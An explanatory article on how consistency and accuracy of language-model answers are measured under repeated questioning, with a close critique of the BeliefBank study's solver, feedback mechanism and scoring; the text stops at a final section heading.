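# Measuring the consistency and accuracy of language-model answers under repeated questioning

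## What is measured when a model is asked again

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can give different answers when asked the same question again. Researchers study this by putting many questions to a model under fixed conditions, often asking one question several times. They then score the answers for consistency, which is how much they agree with each other, and accuracy, which is how well they match an answer key. The 2021 BeliefBank study, an early example, reported that both scores improved over time "in a controlled experimental setting".

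Someone who relies on a model for a medical or legal question wants to know whether tomorrow's answer will match today's, and whether either is true. Philosophers and some computer scientists want to know whether it makes sense to say that a model has beliefs at all. Repeated questioning provides evidence on both questions, but how much depends on what the experimenter repeats and how they count the answers.

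### How a model arrives at an answer

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, the program running the model picks one token based on these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" should be a very likely next token, and once it is added, "Darwin" should be too.

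The network's raw output is a score for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice of token. The program divides every score by the temperature τ before applying softmax, so a token with score u gets the probability exp(u/τ) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. Jurafsky and Martin calculate these probabilities for a vocabulary of four words with scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The top word's probability is 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. At 10, the four probabilities are nearly equal, between 0.23 and 0.27. Temperature zero means always choosing the most likely token.

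Temperature strongly affects how often a model repeats its answer. If the probability of "yes" on a yes-or-no question is 0.70 at temperature 1, the same scores give 0.84 at 0.5 and 0.9998 at 0.1. Lowering the temperature can therefore produce near-perfect repetition without any change to the network or gain in knowledge. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey, *Consistency in Language Models*, that a high temperature may instead inflate inconsistency, because it brings out tokens that the model would normally avoid.

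An experimenter would like to choose the temperature and report it, but many recent models don't allow this. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set it to zero where they could (answers still vary somewhat at zero, because of arithmetic and server load). But they had to leave reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on the provider's default. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, quotes an error message rejecting a temperature of 0.2 because only the default of 1 is allowed. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature can also fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. A comparison of several models may therefore mix temperatures even if the experimenter doesn't want it to.

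### From answers to beliefs

In these experiments, a "belief" means only a statement that a system treats as true. Most studies judge this by the system's answers, and some by the network's internal states.

A single answer is poor evidence of how a model tends to answer. A model with a 0.70 probability of answering "yes" will answer "no" about three times in ten, and an observer who asks once cannot tell whether they got the more likely answer. Asking repeatedly measures this tendency, but inferring a belief from it takes a further step.

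In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) started from interpretationism, the philosophical position that a system has a belief if crediting it with that belief, and with rationality, predicts its actions well enough. They treated each of a model's answers as a noisy reading of one hidden number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief that something is the case. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments. They asked about each case in sixteen ways, some calling for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. To test their approach, they inferred the hidden number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. In their deliberately simple rule linking belief to action, the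 log-odds of acting equal a constant plus a positive multiple of the log-odds of the hidden belief, so a stronger belief can only make the action more likely.

For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the withheld answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best of these models, a single question asking for a probability provided over 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models were harder to predict, and the degree of belief they needed before acting varied with the framing, often rising when the prompt described the action as a bet.

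This is decent evidence that "belief" is a useful predictive label for strong models, at least in one-off decisions about a yes-or-no unknown. Smolin and Wilder claim no more than that, and grant that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, takes a similar position. It compares a model's statements with its beliefs, which it identifies by looking for answers that hold steady across related questions, but it concedes that talk of beliefs in models "remains a subject of debate".

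Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate stretches of reasoning about the same case, then sampled several probability estimates after each stretch. About half of the variation in the estimates was explained by which stretch of reasoning preceded them. A model can therefore reach different positions in different runs before it answers, so disagreement between runs may not be random variation around a single position.

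Answers can also understate what a network contains. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. On facts that appear rarely in that text, a simple classifier reading the network's internal states scored 84%, while the models' answers scored 54%. The classifier's success does not prove that the model uses the information, so it is also imperfect evidence of what the model believes.

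### Three meanings of "over time"

A claim that a model is consistent "over time" can rest on quite different designs.

With independent repeats, the researcher sends the same question many times, each time in a fresh session with nothing carried over. The answers are all draws from one distribution, so their order holds no information.

Other experiments, such as BeliefBank, ask a system a stream of different questions and let it draw on a record of its earlier answers. The horizontal axis of the graph is then the number of questions answered so far, and the score can rise because the record grows, even if the underlying network never changes. A long conversation is somewhat similar, since the earlier answers stay in the text that the model reads.

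Researchers also ask a fixed set of questions, wait some weeks or months, and ask them again. In the meantime, the company that runs the service may have replaced the model behind the product name, so researchers often request a pinned model, a version with a fixed name that is meant not to change. A change in the answers to fixed questions, either over weeks or months or over the turns of a conversation, is called drift.

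Results from one design do not carry over to another. A model could answer "yes" ten times out of ten in March and, after an update, "no" ten times out of ten in April. Independent repeats within each month would show perfect consistency.

### Same words, new words, linked questions

What the researcher repeats matters just as much. Asking "Does a dog have a tail?" ten times in the same words tests run-to-run consistency. Asking "Do dogs have tails?" and "Is it true that a dog has a tail?" tests paraphrase consistency, which is agreement across wordings that mean the same thing. Logical consistency concerns different questions connected by a rule. For example, a model that answers yes when asked whether a poodle is a dog should also answer yes when asked whether a poodle has a tail. Researchers call such a rule a constraint, meaning that if one statement is true, another should be true, or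 should be false. Novikova and colleagues list several logical patterns that studies have tested, including negation (texts with opposite meanings should get opposite verdicts) and symmetry (swapping two inputs should not change the verdict).

Inconsistent answers can reveal an error even without an answer key. If a question has one right answer, two different answers to it cannot both be right, and neither can two answers that together violate a sound constraint. Consistent answers are not necessarily right, because a model can repeat the same error every time or give false answers that fit together.

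Run-to-run variation also affects measurements of the other kinds. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a control for this, using a reasoning task about which things are in front of or behind others. GPT-5 gave matching answers to two identical prompts 93.7% of the time, and to a prompt and its equivalent rewording 85.7% of the time. So about 6 of the roughly 14 points of disagreement under rewording would have appeared with the wording unchanged. Across the six models in that control, the gap between repeating and rewording ranged from 5.9 to 11.1 points. This gap does not isolate the effect of wording, since a model may be less certain about one version of a question than about the other.

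Such a control also matters when interpreting headline figures. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that up to 47% of its sets of paraphrases contained conflicting answers. A set counts as conflicting if even one answer differs, so larger sets have more chances to be counted. Where a model samples its answers, repeating the same wording would also have produced some of the conflicts.

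### Three ways to score agreement

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question ten times, with seven "yes" and three "no".

The majority share is the fraction of answers that match the most common one, here 0.70. Pairwise agreement is the fraction of pairs of answers that match. Ten answers make 45 pairs. The seven "yes" answers form 21 matching pairs and the three "no" answers form 3, which gives 24/45, or 0.53. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) give the general formula in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*. It adds up n(n − 1) for each group of n identical answers and divides the sum by N(N − 1), where N is the total number of answers. In the example that is (42 + 6)/90. They point out that the same formula is a term in Fleiss's older statistic for agreement among several raters.

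The unanimity rate is the share of questions in a set on which every repeated answer is the same, whether right or wrong. The question with the 7–3 split does not count as unanimous, nor would one with a 9–1 split.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. Ten tosses of a fair coin have an average majority share of 0.62 and a pairwise agreement of 0.50, so the 0.53 above is barely better than chance. Some researchers use a statistic that corrects for chance, such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) took this approach, with ten runs per simulated survey respondent at temperature 0.2. On one survey item, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored about 0.97. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on that item and 0.77 on another.

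The number of runs matters most for unanimity, and a unanimity rate reported without it is close to meaningless. If a model gives its usual answer with a probability of 0.95 each time, all its answers will agree about 77% of the time with five runs, about 60% with ten, and less than 1% with a hundred. Expected pairwise agreement stays at about 0.90 regardless of the number of runs.

### Two systems that are each 80% accurate

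Accuracy is usually the share of answers that match the answer key. When true and false statements are unequal in number, researchers often report F1 instead. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Precision is the share of the statements the system called true that are true, and recall is the share of the true statements that the system called true. If 10 of 100 statements are true, a system that answers "false" to everything is 90% accurate but has an F1 of zero. A system that calls 8 of the true statements and 4 of the false ones true is 94% accurate, with a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.73.

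Neither version of accuracy shows how errors are distributed across questions. For example, two systems might answer the same set of yes-or-no questions, with each question asked ten times. One, the fixed system, is always right on 80% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. The other, the variable system, has an 80% chance of being right each time it answers any question, independently of its other answers.

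| | Fixed system | Variable system |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Pairwise agreement | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Questions right ten times out of ten | 80% | about 11% |
| Questions right by majority of ten answers | 80% | about 97% |

The 0.68 is the chance that two answers are both right (0.8 × 0.8) plus the chance that both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2). The 11% is 0.8 to the tenth power. The variable system is a poor choice for anyone who asks once and has to rely on the answer to a particular question, but asking ten times and taking the majority answer removes most of its errors. Repeating a question neither corrects nor reveals the fixed system's errors, but someone who learns which questions it gets wrong can get those answers elsewhere.

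Real systems fall between purely variable and purely fixed. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on business software, ran 555 tasks three times. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 tasks in the second round and 480 in the third, but 15 tasks had switched from pass to fail and 15 from fail to pass. Its average success rate was 85.5%, and it passed 78.2% of the tasks all three times. With the same average, a purely variable system would have passed about 63% of the tasks all three times and a purely fixed one 85.5%, so most of Gemini's failures were concentrated in particular tasks.

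A unanimity rate counts every case in which a model gives the same answer each time, whether that answer is right or wrong, so it helps to separate the two. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which audits medical reasoning over patient records, splits the rate into the share of cases that are always right and the share that are always wrong in the same way. In one comparison on legal documents in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a system called Jev and the language model Astra each repeated the same label on 28 of 30 items, but the repeated label was wrong on five of Jev's 28 and six of Astra's.

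Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, subtracted accuracy from majority share. When models predicted the emoji for a tweet, the difference was 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.39 for GPT-4o. They interpret this as models being confidently wrong. That seems a little strong, since they class the task as subjective, and a "wrong" answer may only mean one that differs from the answer key. On mathematics questions, the two scores were close.

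### What a controlled setting fixes

In a controlled setting, the researcher fixes the questions, answer key, wording, context and model settings, so any remaining variation has few possible sources. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times under constant conditions, including the same surrounding software that lets the model use tools. They then relaxed the conditions in three separate tests, each measuring something the plain repeats left out: one used five paraphrases of each instruction, one simulated tool failures, and one altered data formats.

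Benchmark answer keys are usually trusted more than they should be. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in one of their two benchmarks, a customer-service simulation, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the key. Measured accuracy was significantly higher on the clean tasks than on the full set, but consistency did not reliably improve. This is roughly what one would expect, because a faulty key can mark a good answer wrong every time without reducing agreement among the answers.

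### No agreed vocabulary

Novikova and colleagues reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly agreed definition of consistency and no standard way to assess it. Researchers tended to coin a definition to suit the study at hand, or used a very broad one, or gave none, and some of the definitions contradict each other. The survey calls for standard terms. Studies from 2026 suggest that the call has had little effect so far:

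| What the study computes | Its value for seven right answers and three wrong | Name in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Majority share | 0.70 | "consistency" (Zhang and colleagues); "decisional consistency" (Ye and colleagues) |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.53 | "self-consistency" (Newcomb and Ochoa) |
| Unanimity | fails | "verdict agreement" (*CliniCARE-Bench*); "same answer" (*Same Scores, Different Decisions*) |
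| (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs | 0.16 | "outcome consistency" (Rabanser and colleagues) |

The same ten answers can thus have a "consistency" of 0.70 or 0.16, depending on the measure. Paraphrase studies use other scales. *RoParQ* (2025) takes the standard deviation of accuracy across the wordings of each question, averages it over all questions and reports the negative base-2 logarithm. Halving the average standard deviation therefore adds one point, and the score has no upper limit. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses "consistency" to mean agreement between a model as generator and a model as evaluator. It also reports the majority share over five repeated runs, which averages 0.923, but calls it "stability".

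## The BeliefBank experiment

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce a question-answering system's contradictions without retraining its language model. They quote a real exchange in which a model answered that oxygen is colourless, gave its colour as blue, named oxygen as the gas that plants produce, and then gave the colour of that gas as green. The larger system they built around the model keeps a list of the model's answers (the BeliefBank), changes answers that clash with the rest, and adds some earlier answers to the text of each new question.

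The BeliefBank study set a pattern for later work. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, calls the study's method of scoring a set of beliefs a "gold standard approach". Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) used the study's data in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, in work on making Llama 2 models contradict themselves less.

The experiment used the T5-large version of a question-answering model called Macaw, which newer models have long since overtaken. This version has 770 million parameters and is the smallest of the three sizes that Tafjord and Clark (2021) tested in *General-Purpose Question-Answering with Macaw*. On the harder part of ARC, a set of science questions, it got 57% right, and the largest Macaw got 77%. Its mistakes are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the experiment's method.

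### Beliefs and rules

The system stores each belief as a sentence, a label (true or false) and a weight between 0 and 1. The entry ("a poodle is a dog", T, 0.9) records a fairly strong belief that a poodle is a dog. A label of F counts as belief in the opposite, so ("a poodle is a bird", F, 0.9) records a fairly strong belief that a poodle is not a bird.

The model supplies the initial label and weight for each sentence. The system asks it whether the sentence is true, and the model answers "yes" or "no" with a confidence. Tafjord and Clark explain that Macaw can score each option in a fixed set by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Picking the option with the higher score involves no random sampling, so Macaw should give the same answer every time to the same question in the same context. Run-to-run consistency therefore plays no part in this experiment, in which Kassner and colleagues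 measured logical consistency.

The system stores its constraints as rules about any X, each with a penalty for breaking it. For example, the rule that if "X is a dog" is true, "X has a tail" should be true has a penalty of 0.8. The system uses two rules to express that nothing is both a bird and a fish: if "X is a bird" is true, "X is a fish" should be false, and if "X is a fish" is true, "X is a bird" should be false.

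### How the solver settles a clash

If the model says yes to both "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is a vertebrate", the system needs a way to decide which answer to reject, because they cannot both be true.

Kassner and colleagues treat this as a weighted MaxSAT problem. Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of labelling statements true or false so that a list of logical conditions is met. Often no labelling meets them all, so weighted MaxSAT assigns a penalty to each condition and seeks the labelling with the lowest total penalty for broken conditions. A rule such as "if a poodle is a dog, it has a tail" becomes the condition "a poodle has a tail, or a poodle is not a dog", which is broken only if the labelling says that a poodle is a dog and has no tail. The model's answers are also conditions, and the penalty for overriding each one is the model's confidence in it. A general-purpose program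 called Z3 then searches for the labelling with the lowest total penalty, and the system updates any belief whose label has changed.

The pine example comes from the study, but the weights here are made up. The model has answered yes to "a pine is a tree" (confidence 0.9), "a pine is a vertebrate" (0.8) and "a pine is a plant" (0.7). Under one rule, all trees are plants. Two more rules together mean that nothing can be both a plant and a vertebrate. Each of the three rules has a penalty of 1.

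| What changes | Cost of overriding the model | Cost of broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| "Vertebrate" becomes false | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| "Plant" becomes false | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| "Plant" and "tree" become false | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |

The other four combinations have penalties between 1.7 and 2.9, so the solver correctly drops "vertebrate". The model was more confident of "vertebrate" than of "plant", so if the bank had held only those two beliefs, the solver would have dropped "plant" and kept the error. The belief about trees changes the result, because dropping "plant" now means either breaking a rule or dropping a second belief. This is why the solver can do better as the bank grows.

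A scaling factor, λ, multiplies all the model's confidences and so sets how much weight the solver gives the model's answers relative to the rules. With a very large λ, the solver would hardly ever change an answer, and with λ near zero it would follow the rules almost regardless of the model's answers.

*Language Models with Rationality* (2023), a follow-up from the same group, used a similar solver on networks of beliefs in which the model also supplied the rules linking the statements. After flipping beliefs, the system discarded any rule that still conflicted with them, so the remaining beliefs and rules were consistent by construction.

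### Showing the model its earlier answers

The other mechanism, feedback, adds context to the question before the model answers it. Macaw answered yes when asked whether swallows have gills. When the system put "Swallows are not fish", one of the model's own earlier answers, in front of the question, Macaw answered no.

The system adds three stored beliefs to each new question, a number Kassner and colleagues settled on by trial. They compared two ways of choosing the beliefs. "On-topic" feedback uses three random beliefs about the same animal or plant. "Relevant" feedback uses the rules to find the beliefs that an answer could clash with most strongly. If the question is whether a poodle is an animal, a "no" would clash with "a poodle is a dog" and "a poodle is a mammal", so both are good candidates. The system also considers the beliefs that a "yes" would clash with, and picks the three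 with the strongest clashes overall. If the rules find none, it uses a random on-topic belief instead.

Any of these beliefs may be wrong. It is also a little odd that they help, since they contain only what the model has already answered. Kassner and colleagues say they can only speculate about the reason. The reminder may direct the model's attention to an important fact or settle an ambiguity. For example, "a swallow has wings" shows that the question is about the bird.

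### Where the rules and the answer key came from

Kassner and colleagues collected 2,612 rules, or constraints. They started with 121 general concepts, such as "mammal", from ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense knowledge, and skipped words with several meanings, such as "bat". They turned the database's statements about these concepts into rules and removed the false ones by hand, which left 1,836 implications like the one about dogs and tails. The other 776 rules, in 388 pairs, cover things that exclude each other, based on the assumption that two categories side by side in a taxonomy, such as birds and fish, never overlap.

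They also added weaker rules in the reverse direction, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog, or a cat, or …", with every tailed creature listed. These rules discourage the solver from calling everything false, which would satisfy all the main rules because they apply only when something is true.

The answer key covers 85 animals and plants. For each one, the researchers labelled by hand only the statements that no other statement implies, then used the rules to fill in the rest, for a total of 12,525 labelled statements. For example, if "a poodle is a dog" is marked true, it follows from the rules that "a poodle has a tail" is true and "a poodle is a bird" is false. Kassner and colleagues call the labels "silver", a step below gold, because the rules have exceptions and some labels may be wrong. They also used the same rules to correct the answers and define the consistency score, which limits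 what can be concluded from any gains.

About 10% of the statements are true, according to Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*. Because most are false, the study reports accuracy as F1 on the true statements.

Kassner and colleagues used a separate set of 1,072 labelled facts about seven entities to set λ and two rule weights, one shared by the implications and the exclusion rules and the other for the backward rules. They tried a grid of values for the rule weights and kept those that gave the highest F1 after the solver had run. These settings depended on labelled answers, so the researchers' emphasis that the system has no training data is accurate only for the network, which they never retrained.

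### Ten batches of new questions

The researchers gave the system the questions in ten batches of about 1,250 each. After each batch, they scored everything in the bank so far. The questions differ from batch to batch, so "over time" means only that the system has answered more questions.

Feedback for a question can draw only on answers the bank holds from earlier batches, so questions in the first batch get none. After every batch, the solver runs over all the answers so far and can revise earlier answers in light of new ones.

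*Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021), an earlier draft that its authors have since marked as obsolete, had the system ask the same questions a second time with related answers added as context. It used 27 animals and plants and 4,998 facts. The final study replaced this second round with a stream of new questions.

### The consistency score

Kassner and colleagues define consistency as 1 − τ, where

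τ = (number of violated constraints) ÷ (number of applicable constraints).

A constraint is applicable if the system believes its condition. It is violated if the system believes the condition but not the conclusion. For example, a system might hold six beliefs about a poodle: that it is a dog, has a tail and is an animal, and that it is not a mammal, not a bird and not a plant. Six rules then give:

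| Rule | Applicable? | Violated? |
|---|---|---|
| If a dog, then a mammal | yes | yes |
| If a dog, then has a tail | yes | no |
| If a dog, then not a bird | yes | no |
| If an animal, then not a plant | yes | no |
| If a bird, then not a dog | no | – |
| If a mammal, then an animal | no | – |

One of the four applicable rules is violated, so τ is 0.25 and consistency is 0.75. Changing "not a mammal" to "a mammal" is the right repair, and it raises consistency to 1. Changing "a dog" to "not a dog" also raises consistency to 1, although it is the wrong repair and removes three rules from the count.

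*A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) introduced this measure and called it conditional violation. Global violation, by contrast, divides by all cases, including those where the rule doesn't apply. Li and colleagues tested BERT, an early language model, on deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A, so the verdict should stay the same when the sentences are swapped. One version of BERT broke this rule in 18.6% of all pairs, and in 60.3% of the pairs where it had found a contradiction in at least one direction. They used the conditional measure as well as the global one because a model can lower its global figure by hardly ever finding contradictions.

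Kassner and colleagues adapted the measure slightly. Li and colleagues counted groups of examples in which at least one rule failed, whereas the BeliefBank score counts individual rules. The score also does not include the solver's penalties, so breaking a weak rule counts as much as breaking a strong one.

A model can score fairly well on this consistency measure even when its accuracy has collapsed. In one of their 2024 comparisons, Calanzone and colleagues retrained Macaw on part of BeliefBank's statements, and because most of those statements are false, the model learned to call almost everything false. Its F1 fell to 0.03, but its consistency was 0.72, about the same as Macaw scored without retraining in the original experiment.

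### What happened to the scores

The study compared five configurations: the raw model, each kind of feedback alone, the solver alone, and relevant feedback together with the solver. All figures are percentages.

| Configuration | F1, first batch | F1, last batch | Consistency, first batch | Consistency, last batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 69.2 | 69.3 | 73.2 | 72.5 |
| On-topic feedback | 69.2 | 77.8 | 73.2 | 72.3 |
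| Relevant feedback | 69.2 | 79.5 | 73.2 | 81.0 |
| Solver | 72.3 | 85.8 | 98.2 | 96.0 |
| Relevant feedback and solver | 72.4 | 86.6 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

The raw model's scores barely change between batches because the network and the way it is questioned stay the same. In the other four configurations, F1 rises by 9 to 14 points. The solver contributes more as the bank grows, as in the pine example. It raises F1 above the raw model's by about 3 points after the first batch and about 16 after the last.

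With the solver running, consistency is highest after the first batch and then falls by about two points, probably because a fuller bank brings more rules into play and so more ways to break one. On-topic feedback does not change consistency. Only relevant feedback without the solver produces a clear rise, more than half of which comes in the second batch. The claim that both scores improve over time therefore fits F1 well, but most of the improvement in consistency is over the raw model, and the solver produces it immediately.

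On-topic feedback made the answers considerably more accurate but no more consistent with each other.

Nearly all of the raw Macaw model's errors were false statements that it accepted, such as "A poodle is a bathroom". It recognised about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it called true were true. If a tenth of the statements are true, these figures imply that it judged roughly 91% of all statements correctly, compared with about 90% for answering "no" every time. Rejecting more of the false statements can therefore raise F1 a great deal, and the exclusion rules are well suited to that.

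Kassner and colleagues report one figure for each configuration and batch, but not how much it varies with question order. They note that feedback is sensitive to order, so small differences, such as the 0.8 points of F1 between the solver alone and the full system, may not mean much. The large differences are less likely to be due to chance.

### Three further tests

Adding text to a question might change the answers regardless of the text's content. To test this, the researchers fed back random beliefs about other animals and plants. The system finished at about 72% F1 and 74% consistency, which they describe as not significantly different from the raw model, though they report no statistical test. Its F1 was nearly 3 points above the raw model's, compared with more than 8 points above when the random beliefs were about the animal or plant in the question. Most of the benefit of feedback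 therefore seems to come from its content.

Another variant, called "omniscient", tested whether the gradual build-up of answers matters. The researchers collected the raw model's answers to every question, then asked each question again with relevant feedback chosen from all the other answers. This made far more feedback available for each question than in the batch version, where early questions have little or none. Yet F1 reached only 74.5%, against 79.5% for relevant feedback in batches. Kassner and colleagues attribute the difference to the batch version's use of answers that earlier feedback has already improved, while the omniscient version uses only raw answers. This is the study's best evidence that accumulating answers has an effect that a single round of extra context does not, although it is only one comparison.

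They also had a person correct all the wrong beliefs in the bank, six on average, after the first batch. The system then carried on with the solver as before. Final F1 and consistency each rose by 2 points, beyond the direct effect of the corrected beliefs. Kassner and colleagues call the test brief and the result preliminary, but it suggests that one correct answer can repair others through the rules, as the belief about trees did for the pine.

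### Corrections that went wrong

The same process can spread errors. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver changed this to "a rat is a cat". The bank also held that rats catch mice and have tails, and under many weak rules such facts were evidence that an animal is a cat. The solver made the change despite a strong rule that cats are felines and the system's belief that a rat is not a feline.

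For illustration, the penalty might be 0.9 for overriding the model and 1.0 for breaking the feline rule, for a total of 1.9. Breaking ten weak rules at 0.2 each would add up to 2.0, so calling the rat a cat gives the lower total. Enough weak rules can therefore outweigh a good one, and the outcome depends on how many rules of each kind the researchers happened to collect. Tuning the weights on the seven extra entities did not prevent this.

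Feedback could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Without feedback, Macaw correctly answered that a poodle is a dog. But it had earlier answered, wrongly, that a poodle is not a mammal, and when the system fed this back as context, Macaw denied that a poodle is a dog. The two answers were then consistent, but both were false. This is the wrong repair that received a perfect consistency score in the toy calculation above.

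### The same model in other hands

Two later studies reported much higher scores for the raw model than the original did. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, used the same size of Macaw, BeliefBank's facts, and the same measures of accuracy (F1) and consistency (1 − τ). Their raw model scored 83.1% F1 and 83.5% consistency, compared with 69.3% and 72.5% in the original. Calanzone and colleagues (2024) reported similar scores of 81% and 83%.

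The datasets differed slightly. Both later groups count 12,636 facts, while the original paper has 12,525, and Mitchell and colleagues list 4,060 constraints. But 111 extra facts cannot account for a 14-point gap in F1. The question format may explain more of the gap. Mitchell and colleagues asked questions such as "Is it true that a lion is able to drink liquids?" and offered "Yes." and "No." as multiple-choice options. Neither group tested this explanation.

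The solver had less room to improve on the higher baseline. When Mitchell and colleagues ran their own MaxSAT procedure with BeliefBank's rules, F1 rose from 83.1% to 86.2%, a gain of about 3 points, compared with 16 in the original study. Consistency rose to 93.4%. They then replaced BeliefBank's rules with a second language model that estimated which answers support or contradict each other. This raised F1 further, to 91.4%, but consistency, still scored against BeliefBank's rules, was slightly lower at 92.0%.

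## What BeliefBank's scores do and do not show

Neither BeliefBank's figures nor later studies that reused its data or its measure give much support to the idea that a consistency score can replace an answer key. Kassner and colleagues concluded that the solver and feedback gave their system "more consistent beliefs" and made its answers more accurate. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* makes the stronger claim that logically consistent models "can be directly verified for correctness without requiring complicated benchmarks". If that were right, consistency scores would be very useful for questions that have no answer key.

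### Scores that move separately

The five configurations rank in almost the same order on consistency and F1, which fits the idea that consistency and accuracy go together. Over the ten batches, however, the two scores did not always rise together. On-topic feedback raised F1 but not consistency, and with the solver alone, consistency fell slightly as F1 rose.

Correcting an error can make a set of answers less consistent. Suppose a model accepts both "a swallow is a fish" and "a swallow has gills". Both answers are wrong, but they satisfy the rule that fish have gills. If feedback corrects only the answer about gills, F1 goes up, but the answers now violate the rule. Kassner and colleagues don't say whether this happened with on-topic feedback, though it would explain why the answers got better without becoming more consistent.

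When the consistency and accuracy scores rise together, it is partly because the same mistakes lower both. With a tenth of the statements true, the raw model's recall of about 98% and precision of about 54% imply that it said yes to about 18% of all statements, including about 9% of the false ones. It could break a rule without accepting a false statement only if it accepted a true condition and rejected a true conclusion. If its errors were independent, that would happen about 2% of the time, yet it violated more than 27% of the applicable rules. Most violations therefore probably involved a false statement that the model had accepted, and such errors also kept its F1 low. Correcting them can raise both scores even if consistency and accuracy have no general connection.

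### One set of rules, used three times

The solver enforces the same rules that define the consistency score and that produced many of the "silver" labels in the answer key.

The consistency result is close to circular, since the solver works to remove the same violations that the score counts. Kassner and colleagues take the score of about 95% as a sign that the solver "is doing its job well", and it is hard to conclude much more from it.

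F1 can rise even when the system becomes less accurate. For example, the rules might include "if X is a cat, X has a tail", and one of the animals might be a Manx cat, a breed that often has no tail. A person labels "a Manx cat is a cat" as true, and the rule then labels "a Manx cat has a tail" as true. A model that correctly says a Manx cat has no tail gets lower F1 and consistency scores. If the solver changes that answer to match the rule, both scores rise, although the new answer is wrong. Such cases may be rare, since the researchers removed false rules by hand, but they don't estimate how rare.

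Even if every rule were true, some of the gain would come from the design of the test. The answer key is one of the sets of answers that fit the rules, so making the system's answers fit the rules better tends to bring them closer to the key. The improvement is real, but part of it comes from knowledge that people put into the rules, and it would not carry over to subjects for which nobody has written rules.

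Someone could test how much of the gain is built in by labeling a random sample of the derived statements without looking at the rules, then recalculating F1 before and after the repairs. If the gain held up on those labels, that would mostly resolve the concern about the answer key. For consistency, one could withhold some rules from the solver and score the system only on those. One would need to choose these rules carefully, because a solver given "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are animals" will enforce "dogs are animals" even if that rule is withheld.

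The study's F1 scores can reasonably be defended as measuring more than consistency. People labelled the facts from which the others follow, so a system that took a poodle for a fish and accepted everything that follows from this would be consistent but still get a poor F1. On-topic feedback, which doesn't use the rules, also raises F1 by 8.5 points over the raw model, about half of the full system's gain. Repairing answers with the rules therefore cannot explain the whole gain, although the rules still shaped the answer key. Kassner and colleagues describe the setting as "restricted", with few relations, entities and constraints.

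The work of Mitchell and colleagues provides further evidence on their side. Their method, ConCoRD, replaces BeliefBank's rules with a second model's estimates of how pairs of answers are related. It ignores the less confident estimates and passes the rest to a solver. With Macaw-Large, the estimates beat BeliefBank's own rules on F1 but not on consistency. With a larger Macaw of about 3 billion parameters, they did better on both:

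| Macaw-3B | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 85.5% | 87.1% |
| Repaired with BeliefBank's rules | 90.5% | 93.6% |
| Repaired with ConCoRD's estimates | 93.1% | 94.7% |

The F1 gain doesn't depend on repairing the answers with the rules that produced the labels. ConCoRD changed 1,000 of this model's answers, correcting 723 and introducing errors in 277.

ConCoRD is not completely separate from the answer key, however. It uses a small model to turn each question into a statement, and Mitchell and colleagues trained that model partly on half of BeliefBank's silver facts and their correct answers. They used the other half to decide when to stop training. The small model only rewords questions, so any leak of the answers is probably minor, but they did not test for one.

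Which relations matter seems to depend on the model. For Macaw-Large, contradictions alone raised F1 from 83.1% to 89.2%, while entailments alone lowered it slightly to 82.7%. One would expect this pattern from a model whose main fault is accepting false statements. For Macaw-3B, entailments alone gave a higher F1 (91.7%) than contradictions alone (86.5%).

### Answer keys made without the rules

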